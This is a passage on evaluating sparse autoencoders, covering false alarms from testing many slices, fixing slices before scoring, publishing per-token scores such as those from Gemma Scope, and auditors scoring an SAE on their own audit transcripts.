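An evaluator who tries enough slices will find one that looks bad. If an SAE has no real weakness and the evaluator tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

A developer could also publish only the slices on which the SAE does well. Fixing the list of slices, the norm cut-off and the sample sizes before scoring prevents both problems. Someone who notices a new weakness can still investigate it by defining the slice on half of the documents and scoring it on the other half.

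Developers could also publish the scores for each token so that others could choose how to group them. Gemma Scope's main evaluation covered about 2.1 million tokens. Recording six numbers for each, such as its position, vector length, L0, squared error, loss increase and KL divergence, would take about 50 megabytes at 4 bytes per number, compared with the roughly 20 pebibytes of activations the project stored to train the SAEs. Google may not want to release its pretraining text, but most of these numbers reveal little about it. An evaluation on public conversations could also include the text.

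A list of slices can't include a kind of input that nobody has thought of. A high percentile of the error or a list of the worst tokens in a large, varied collection may reveal some of these inputs, but only if the collection contains them.

The auditor can also score the SAE on the audit's own transcripts. FVU, L0 and KL divergence need no labels, so this works even for behavior that nobody anticipated. If the SAE reconstructs a passage badly, the auditor knows not to rely on the absence of an alarming latent there. A good score is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because an accurate reconstruction could still omit a concept that accounts for little of the variance.
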